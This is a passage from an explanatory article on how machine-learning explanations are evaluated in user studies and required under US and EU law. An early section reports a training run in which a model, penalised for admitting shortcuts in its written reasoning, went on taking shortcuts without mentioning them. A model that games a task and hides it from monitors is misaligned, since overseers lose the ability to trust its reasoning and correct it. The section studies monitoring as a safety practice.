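Language models can also produce explanations in words, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning and ask follow-up questions. But LIME calculates its explanation by querying the model, whereas written reasoning is more of the model's output and may not give the real reason for a decision. For example, a model may write that it refused an application because of low income when the postcode made the difference, and this explanation will read as well as an accurate one.

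Wang and colleagues tested a limited form of this. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether its own hate speech verdicts relied on bias. It flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less biased on average than the ones it cleared. They also asked it to name the five words in each comment that best explained the verdict, and counted the verdict as biased if a group word was among them. This worked better. Average unfairness was 3.55 for the flagged verdicts and 1.49 for the rest, but the attribution method separated the two sets far more sharply. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, was better at judging whether Qwen's verdicts were biased, but its choice of words was no more revealing. Today's leading models are much more capable than either and might do better. Wang and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, so their results cover short answers and chosen words,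 not full written reasoning.

Developers do use that reasoning to watch for bad behaviour. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a task, a monitor can catch it. Developers could also penalise the model in training whenever it writes such a thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

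A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or just by writing about them less. Both reduce it equally, because the penalty depends only on the text. Anyone who monitors the reasoning afterwards will see fewer admissions but cannot tell from the text alone how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. The explanation was useful as evidence partly because training had not pushed the model to make it look good.

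The same problem can affect attributions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers with an added penalty on the attribution given to group words. This often made the classifiers fairer with little or no loss of accuracy. However, explanations based on attention, a measure of which words a network draws on as it processes a text, became much less useful for detecting the bias that remained, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Deleting a word and observing the change in the output still worked well. Training can probably change a network's attention without changing its verdicts, but it can't easily reduce the measured effect of deleting a word without reducing that word's real influence.

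This suggests that anyone who uses explanations both to correct a model and to check it should keep at least one check out of training. If an employer penalises its screening model for mentioning applicants' ethnicity in its written reasoning, the mentions will probably stop, whether or not the model still favours some names over others. To find out, the employer will have to submit the same CV under different names and compare the decisions.

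## Experiments with people who use explanations

Researchers can use a computer to measure how closely an explanation matches a model, but they have to test explanations on people to learn what a loan officer, an auditor or an engineer will do after reading one. The choice of measure matters, because people can feel well informed without making better decisions, and can rate a model as unfair without being able to tell unfair models from fair ones.

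### Making better decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. Many experiments compared several conditions, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary.

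On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. However, this comparison is between experiments that differ in many other ways, and it treats all explanations as one category, so the effects of helpful and harmful kinds could cancel out.

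In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Most of these explanations were presumably text written by a language model, so we can't assume the same for LIME or SHAP. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

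A gain in accuracy over people working alone can also be misleading. Suppose a loan officer judges 60 percent of applications correctly and an AI judges 80 percent correctly. If an explanation persuades the officer to accept every recommendation, the officer's accuracy rises to 80 percent, but the officer is no better at noticing when the AI is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about experiments in which explanations seemed to help. Researchers usually want appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure that, they have to score the two kinds of case separately.

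In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how 26 volunteers, most of them experienced with machine learning, used explanations of an AI's predictions. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction, thinking aloud. For eight cases they also saw a LIME explanation. For the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

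The AI was right about 62.5 percent of the cases. Participants alone scored 61 percent on incomes and 60 percent on professions. With LIME they scored 61 and 64 percent, and with similar cases they scored 71 percent on both, which beat both the AI and their own unaided judgement. Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues give for the two tasks shows where the difference arose:

| Explanation | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
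|---|---|---|
| LIME | 73% alone, 88% with AI | 40% alone, 21% with AI |
| Similar cases | 68% alone, 88% with AI | 49% alone, 44% with AI |

When the AI was right, people were equally accurate whether they saw LIME's highlighted words or similar cases. When it was wrong, LIME users abandoned many of their own correct answers, while people who saw similar cases mostly kept theirs. One participant complained that LIME's highlighted words made them "think less".

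The similar cases helped partly because they revealed the AI's mistakes. In 23 of the judgements, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the new case every time, and participants got 20 of the 23 right. A lender would find it harder to show whether the AI was right about similar cases, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

These results are tentative because the sample was small and Chen and colleagues deliberately included more AI errors than usual, which makes any warning of an error more useful. Every participant who saw the AI's prediction also saw an explanation, so the experiment compares two explanations but can't show what either adds to the prediction alone.

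Two experiments with professional fraud analysts did include that comparison. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to accept or reject online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, far more than in normal work.

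Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15 percent and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also estimated how much of the possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. Some of the explanations were fake and listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

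| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Average time, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Plus risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Plus SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Plus LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
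| Plus random features | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Plus irrelevant features | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

In the first study, the score seemed to reduce accuracy and explanations seemed to restore most of it, but the restoration was not statistically significant. In the second, the score improved accuracy, and explanations took extra time without improving it further. Real explanations led to no better decisions than fake ones.

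Accuracy is a poor measure here. With a fraud rate of 15 percent, an analyst who approved everything would be about 85 percent accurate, better than the analysts did in any condition. This is partly why Amarasinghe and colleagues prefer to measure lost revenue, where an undetected fraud costs more than a wrongly blocked sale.

The explanations did change how the analysts felt. They said they were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME. They also recognised the fake explanations as poor information, but decided about as well with them. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen LIME, although the analysts lost the most revenue with it (this difference was not significant).

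The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. They also reviewed only the transactions the model was least certain about, where the data may contain little more for anyone to find. A calculation like the one Guo and colleagues propose would show how much an explanation could have added.

### Judging fairness

A fraud analyst's decision is right or wrong, but people disagree about what makes a model fair, so researchers often just ask participants for a rating. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, recruited 160 American workers through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker read about six defendants and a model's prediction of whether each would reoffend, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. Dodge and colleagues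 trained the model on COMPAS data and gave each worker one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | Scope | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | How strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending |
| Demographic | Global | What share of past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | Which changes to this defendant's features would change the prediction |
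| Case-based | Local | How many past defendants with the same features had the predicted outcome |

The researchers tested two kinds of unfairness. To test unfairness across the whole model, they showed half of the workers a model that was trained on the original data and treated being African American as evidence that a defendant would reoffend. The other half saw a model trained on data adjusted to remove most of that effect. To test unfairness in particular cases, they used six defendants, two of whom would get a different prediction from the original model if their race were different.

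Workers rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Local explanations made the difference between the two kinds of prediction clearer. Sensitivity explanations did this best, because they stated explicitly that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. Case-based explanations lowered fairness ratings somewhat overall, while global explanations raised them among people who already trusted machine learning.

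The explanation affected workers differently. A third of them thought that using race was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. They may have understood the explanation and had no objection to the use of race. A fairness rating therefore reflects both what someone has noticed and what they believe is right or wrong.

The choice of defendants also favored local explanations. A third of the predictions that workers saw depended on race, compared with only 23 out of about a thousand in the test data. Someone who read six explanations at random would have had roughly a 13 percent chance of seeing even one such prediction. An auditor would therefore need a way to find these cases before sensitivity explanations could reveal the problem.

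In that experiment, race was an explicit feature. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model discriminates through a proxy. They analysed responses from 350 online participants, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The data came from real loans, but the researchers added an invented gender or university for each applicant. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for two of five women and three of five men.

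Some participants also saw a chart of how each feature had influenced the prediction. These were its effects before Goyal and colleagues told anyone that the model was biased:

| Outcome | Chart included gender | Chart included university |
|---|---|---|
| Participants noticed unfairness | More often | No significant change |
| Women's approval rate relative to men's | Fell | Fell |
| Accuracy | Rose | Rose |

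Participants who saw gender in the chart recognised the model's bias, yet they approved fewer women than participants without the chart. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions rather than challenge them.

The higher accuracy needs careful interpretation because the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid less often. Anyone who copied the model's bias would therefore also tend to score better. The decisions became less fair by demographic parity, but another fairness measure might give a different result.

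Before the second round, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were mostly female. Without charts, people who got both facts became more aware of the proxy bias, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. With charts, both their awareness and their decisions improved. Participants apparently needed to know what the university indicated about gender as well as how much weight the model gave it. Because everyone received some warning before the second round, part of the change could have come from practice.

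Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked whether explanations help people correct unfair mistakes or only change which AI recommendations they overrule. They paid 600 online participants to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy. All participants got the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, a second saw LIME highlight words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw it highlight words associated with gender. The two sets of highlights came from different models that made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies.

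The AI's recommendations were right for eight people. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes: it labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI as less fair and overruled it more. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the experiment, Gallaga puts the difference between the two explanation groups at 4.5 percentage points. But the extra overrulings were no more accurate, and neither explanation improved overall accuracy.

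Even so, the gendered explanations narrowed the gaps in error rates between men and women, while the job-related ones widened them. An imaginary participant shows how gaps can narrow without better judgement. Suppose she overrules "teacher" for two women, one of whom is really a professor and one of whom is really a teacher:

| Result | Accepts every recommendation | Overrules two |
|---|---|---|
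| Correct decisions | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Professors called teachers | 3 of 4 women, 0 of 3 men | 2 of 4 women, 0 of 3 men |
| Teachers called professors | 0 of 3 women, 3 of 4 men | 1 of 3 women, 3 of 4 men |
| Gaps between women and men | 75 and 75 points | 50 and 42 points |

She has corrected one mistake and made another, yet both gaps have shrunk. If an employer used these labels to choose who saw an advertisement for professorships, the change might well be an improvement, because more women professors would see it. But the smaller gaps don't show that she can tell when the AI is wrong, and the same habit would do harm if the AI's mistakes did not follow stereotypes.

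The fairness ratings are an even less reliable measure of whether the outcome was fair. Both groups with explanations saw identical recommendations, so neither AI treated women better than the other, and participants were reacting to the highlighted words.

### Finding faults

Developers should find explanations easier to use, since they know the technology and want to find the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted common problems in an income dataset and watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine a model trained on it. Six used a generalised additive model, whose separate curves are easy to plot, and five used SHAP with a collection of decision trees. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

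| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data come from 1994 and may not fit present conditions | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages among some high earners were filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features record the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
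| One employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The average participant found about two and a half of the six problems. That average overstates how much the tools helped, because a careful data scientist could have found the first two problems without any chart. Participants had 44 chances in total to spot the other four problems and did so 11 times. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

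The planted ages made predicted income jump at exactly 38, which should have looked odd. One participant noticed the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." In the newsgroup example from Ribeiro and colleagues, it's hard to think of a reason why the word "Posting" would indicate atheism, whereas it's much easier to explain why people might earn more at a certain age.

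Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw genuine charts, and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. People with rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few mentioned a specific suspicion, and as a group they were no less willing to put the model into use. Of all participants, about two-thirds rated the model as ready.

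Neither part of the research included a group without an explainer, so we can't tell whether the tools helped or hindered. The results do show that experts can miss a fault even when an accurate chart displays it.

### Getting a better decision

None of these experiments put participants in the position of someone who has been refused a loan. That person might want to find a change that would get them approved, or a mistake that would win an appeal, and a high fairness rating would not show that they had found either. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examined how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision affect people's perceptions of fairness. Those perceptions matter to an organisation that wants people to accept its procedures, but someone could think an appeals process was fair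 and still lose a strong case because the explanation led them to argue about the wrong feature.

To test recourse, researchers could give refused applicants limited time and money, let them choose what to change, and count how many the model approves when they reapply. They could test whether people can contest decisions by planting errors in some applicants' records and counting how many people find them. This second experiment should also include applicants whose records are correct, because if an explanation led everyone to appeal, every error would be caught but much effort would be wasted.

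### One explainer, several tasks

Researchers have tried some explainers on more than one task, but with different models and participants each time. LIME did not improve accuracy in either Chen and colleagues' experiment or Schoeffer and colleagues', which both used biographies from the same public collection. SHAP did not help the fraud analysts, and data scientists found it harder to read than an additive model. Showing similar cases did well in Chen and colleagues' experiment but lowered fairness ratings in Dodge and colleagues'. However, Chen and colleagues' participants saw two individual cases with the AI's past mistakes, while Dodge and colleagues' saw mainly percentages, so these are hardly the same explainer.

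The choice of participants also limits what these experiments can show. Many were online workers who would never meet the defendants or borrowers they judged, and whose own prospects didn't depend on the result. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that such workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experiments with online workers may therefore underestimate what professionals could gain, although the results for fraud analysts and data scientists give little reason for optimism.

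A proper test would use the same models and explainers for every task. The researchers could write the rules for a set of artificial lenders, so that they knew which ones disadvantaged a group, which contained faults, and what would get each applicant approved. They would then assign participants at random to one of five conditions: the decision alone, a counterfactual, SHAP values, similar past cases with their outcomes, or a fake explanation that lists irrelevant features. Each participant would do one of these tasks:

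| Participant | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Choose affordable changes and reapply | Share approved |
| Applicant considering an appeal | Decide whether the record contains an error | Errors found, minus false claims |
| Loan officer | Accept or overrule recommendations | Accuracy, separately for right and wrong recommendations |
| Auditor | Decide which lenders disadvantage a group | Unfair lenders caught, minus fair ones accused |
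| Developer | Find planted faults | Faults found, minus false reports |

The subtractions use rates, so auditors can't score well merely by becoming more suspicious. An auditor who accused every lender would score 100 percent minus 100 percent, or zero. Afterwards, everyone would rate how well informed they felt and how fair the model seemed, and the researchers could check whether either rating predicted the scores. A sixth condition could let auditors and developers query the model directly, because Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes explanations redundant.

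For our lender, the theory suggests that the explanation "earn 8 more" would work best for the refused applicant and SHAP for the auditor. The researchers could put this to a harder test by letting some lenders choose SHAP's reference group and checking whether auditors still notice the ten points for the postcode.

Such an experiment would be large. Suppose an explainer raises the share of people who succeed from 60 to 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

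(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 people

if each person makes one judgement. Five conditions and five tasks make 25 groups, or about 8,800 people. Testing whether an explainer helps 10 points more on one task than on another takes twice as many in each group, because it compares two differences and each has its own random error. Having each person judge several cases would reduce these numbers, which would be essential for auditors and developers, since few researchers could recruit hundreds of them for every condition.

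## Legal duties and practice in organisations

The law already requires many organisations to explain their models' decisions. American lenders have had to give refused applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, and European law now gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. Legal texts and interviews show what lawmakers require and what organisations do, but only experiments like those above can establish whether an explanation helps the person who gets it. The legal texts are still informative about the three purposes, because lawmakers have mostly required one kind of evidence for transparency and another for fairness.

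### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, with its 1976 amendments, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been responsible for it since 2011. Its section *§ 1002.9 Notifications* covers what a lender must tell the people it refuses. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Stating that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough.

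The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

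A lawful notice can therefore list the top features from a ranking without their numbers or signs. The refused applicant, who earns 42 thousand and lives outside the favoured postcode, might receive a letter that lists "income" and "area of residence". This is less useful for planning than "earn 8 thousand more" because it sets no target, but it could still help the applicant notice if the lender has an old address on file.

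The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. At our lender, people who just passed with exactly 50 points earn either 40 thousand inside the favoured postcode or 50 thousand outside it. The applicant's shortfalls therefore depend on how many of these people live inside:

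| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on postcode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, half in the favoured postcode | 0 | 5 | Postcode |
| People who just passed, half in the favoured postcode | 3 | 5 | Postcode |
| People who just passed, a fifth in the favoured postcode | 6 | 2 | Income |

Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the earlier SHAP values with their signs reversed. The lender could easily list both factors here, but if there were fifty factors and room for only four, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

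These rules limit the lender's freedom to choose a comparison group. In our earlier example, the lender hid the ten points by computing SHAP values against successful applicants from the applicant's own area. Neither accepted method uses that comparison group, and a regulator could object that the lender had omitted a principal reason.

The two methods described in the commentary assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. Many machine-learning models don't work this way, so the lender has to use an explainer to get a number for each factor. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but it's hard to know what counts as similar when neither of the two methods applies to the model. Caraker and colleagues also found that retraining a model can change the main reason given for a decision.

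In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on the CFPB's sample form if those reasons were inaccurate or too vague. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The regulation still requires specific reasons and the commentary still requires accurate ones, so lenders with complex models have the same basic duty as before. But applicants can no longer cite a current CFPB statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from that duty.

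One refusal can also require two lists of reasons. If the lender used a credit score, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. According to the commentary, this list does not count as the reasons for the refusal. If an applicant passes the automated scoring and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so an explainer run on the scoring model would not provide them.

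### Correct reasons and unequal outcomes

Suppose our lender writes to the four people it refused in the example with six applicants. It compares each of them with the average applicant, who gets 42 points for income and 5 for postcode, and lists every factor on which the person falls short:

| Refused applicant | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|
| Earns 36, favoured postcode | Income |
| Earns 36, elsewhere | Income, area of residence |
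| Earns 42, elsewhere | Area of residence |
| Earns 48, elsewhere | Area of residence |

Every letter is correct. In the original example, all of group A lived in the favoured postcode. Suppose instead that group A consisted of the person earning 42 in the favoured postcode and the people earning 36 and 48 elsewhere. The lender would still send the same four letters, but it would approve one person in three from each group, and the gap in approval rates would fall from 67 points to zero.

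A collection of accurate notices is not enough to reveal a disparity. Someone also has to count the approvals and identify each applicant's group. The group can be hard to identify because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so testers often have to estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses.

Testing for discrimination has become a separate business. Two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, joined two non-profit organisations in suing the CFPB over a revised ECOA rule that directly affects their work (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). BLDS provides statistical analyses to banks and government agencies, and SolasAI develops software.

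The change concerns the "effects test", part of Regulation B since 1977. Under this test, a lending practice could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate if it disproportionately affected a protected group and the lender could not justify it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB then removed the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) and declared that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. It argued that the Act's text does not mention effects and that the test had rested on reports from Congress instead.

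The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and lenders must follow it for now. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, final briefs are due on January 12, 2027, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on October 29.

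Disparate-impact claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. A lender that deliberately uses a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for a protected attribute still breaks the federal credit rules.

Our lender's legal position now depends heavily on where the ten points came from. If a manager chose them to keep out group B, the lender has discriminated intentionally. If a model learned them from repayment records, the approval rates might once have supported a claim under Regulation B, but they no longer do on their own. SHAP would give the postcode −5 in both cases, and the approval rates would be the same. To hold the lender accountable, an investigator would need emails, design documents and testimony about why it adopted the points.

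The 2026 changes did not affect the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which summarises them, lists no changes to the notices that refused applicants receive. The government thus removed one of the main legal grounds for challenging a disparity but kept the duty to explain, a combination that would make little sense if the explanations were the way to detect disparities.

### The European right to an explanation

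Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. National or EU law can also authorise these decisions, with its own safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

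Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the EU settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had already decided in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

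Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which did little to explain why the phone company had turned her down. An expert for the court in Vienna proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that the company list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

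The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

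That suggestion is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. "Earn 8 more" is one such counterfactual, but it is probably not sufficient, because our lender also used the applicant's address. "Earn 8 more, or live in the other postcode" would cover both inputs. The American rule requires less here, since "area of residence" alone can be enough.

The Court reasoned that people need an explanation because they must understand the reasons for a decision before they can give their view of it or contest it. Even an explanation that fully met this aim would not show whether Dun & Bradstreet gave lower scores to women or to immigrants. The list of other people's scores might have helped show this, but only alongside information about who those people were.

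CK also had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to verify it. The Court of Justice required an account of what the company actually did, and pointed out that CK could check her own data under another part of Article 15. The Court did not require companies to give people the means to test an explanation against the model.

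If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

This procedure partly addresses the concern of Bordt and colleagues that an operator controls the explanation in a dispute, because an outsider can now inspect the disputed material. But deciding what CK may see does not test whether the explanation is true. To test that, the authority would probably need to submit altered applications or recalculate some scores, and the GDPR allows it to demand all the information it needs for its work.

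### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats AI mainly as a matter of product safety. It places most duties on providers and deployers. A company that develops a credit-scoring system and sells it is a provider, and a bank that uses the system is a deployer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

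Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the outputs and use them properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A bank that buys a scoring system might therefore learn that it makes more mistakes about younger applicants, but Article 13 gives the applicants no right to that information.

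Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, examine a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care, for example by predicting how much longer each patient will need to stay. The provider must give the hospital information about the system, and the hospital must assign trained people to oversee it, but the Act contains few duties aimed directly at helping those people understand a prediction. Hummel and colleagues think explainers could fill part of this gap, though they acknowledge that explainers alone cannot satisfy the Act. They studied one system still in development and did not test whether explanations improved decisions.

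Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the main provision for affected people. It gives them a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on an AI system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, so it could help an applicant whom a loan officer refused after seeing a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

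The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 13 will therefore not bind the provider of a credit-scoring system until December 2027.

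It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering the bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Unless something else postpones it, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's original general application date. A bank could argue that it does not yet apply, because the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in Chapter III. If applicants can already use Article 86, banks also have the practical problem of explaining systems whose providers do not yet have to give them the instructions that Article 13 requires.

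Once all these rules apply, each party will be entitled to different information:

| Recipient | Under the GDPR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | An explanation of how the company used their data, a copy of the data, and a chance to contest an automated decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deployer | Usually nothing, since it is the one that owes the explanation | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and interpretation, with results for particular groups where appropriate |
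| Regulator or court | The information it needs, including trade secrets | Technical documentation, logs, data sets and, if testing is not enough, source code |

Most of the material needed to compare groups is in the bottom row. An affected person gets an account of one decision, while a regulator can get the data and documents needed to test the system on many people.

Comparing groups may also require sensitive data about ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change helps organisations test for discrimination but does not change the explanations individuals receive. Testing and explanation have separate rules, as they do in the United States.

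### Six kinds of explanation in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to write guidance on explaining AI. The consultation draft, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), links explanations to all three purposes. It argues that making a decision about someone without any explanation is unlikely to be fair, because this can limit their autonomy. Explanations also help an organisation to be transparent, and it can show that it is accountable by giving people explanations and documenting that it did so.

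One explanation may not be enough. Fairness in data protection law is broader than equal treatment between groups, and includes being open with people and considering their interests. Equal treatment comes under the Equality Act 2010. The draft states that organisations must be able to show that their AI systems do not treat people worse because of a protected characteristic or have a worse impact on those who share one. A record that our lender sent every refused applicant a letter would be little evidence of that.

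The guidance itself distinguishes six types of explanation. Here is how they might apply to our lender:

| Type | What it covers | Example | Could an explainer supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Income of 42, no points for postcode, 50 needed | Yes |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The head of credit risk and how to appeal | No |
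| Data | Which data the organisation used, and how | The application form and past loan records | Partly |
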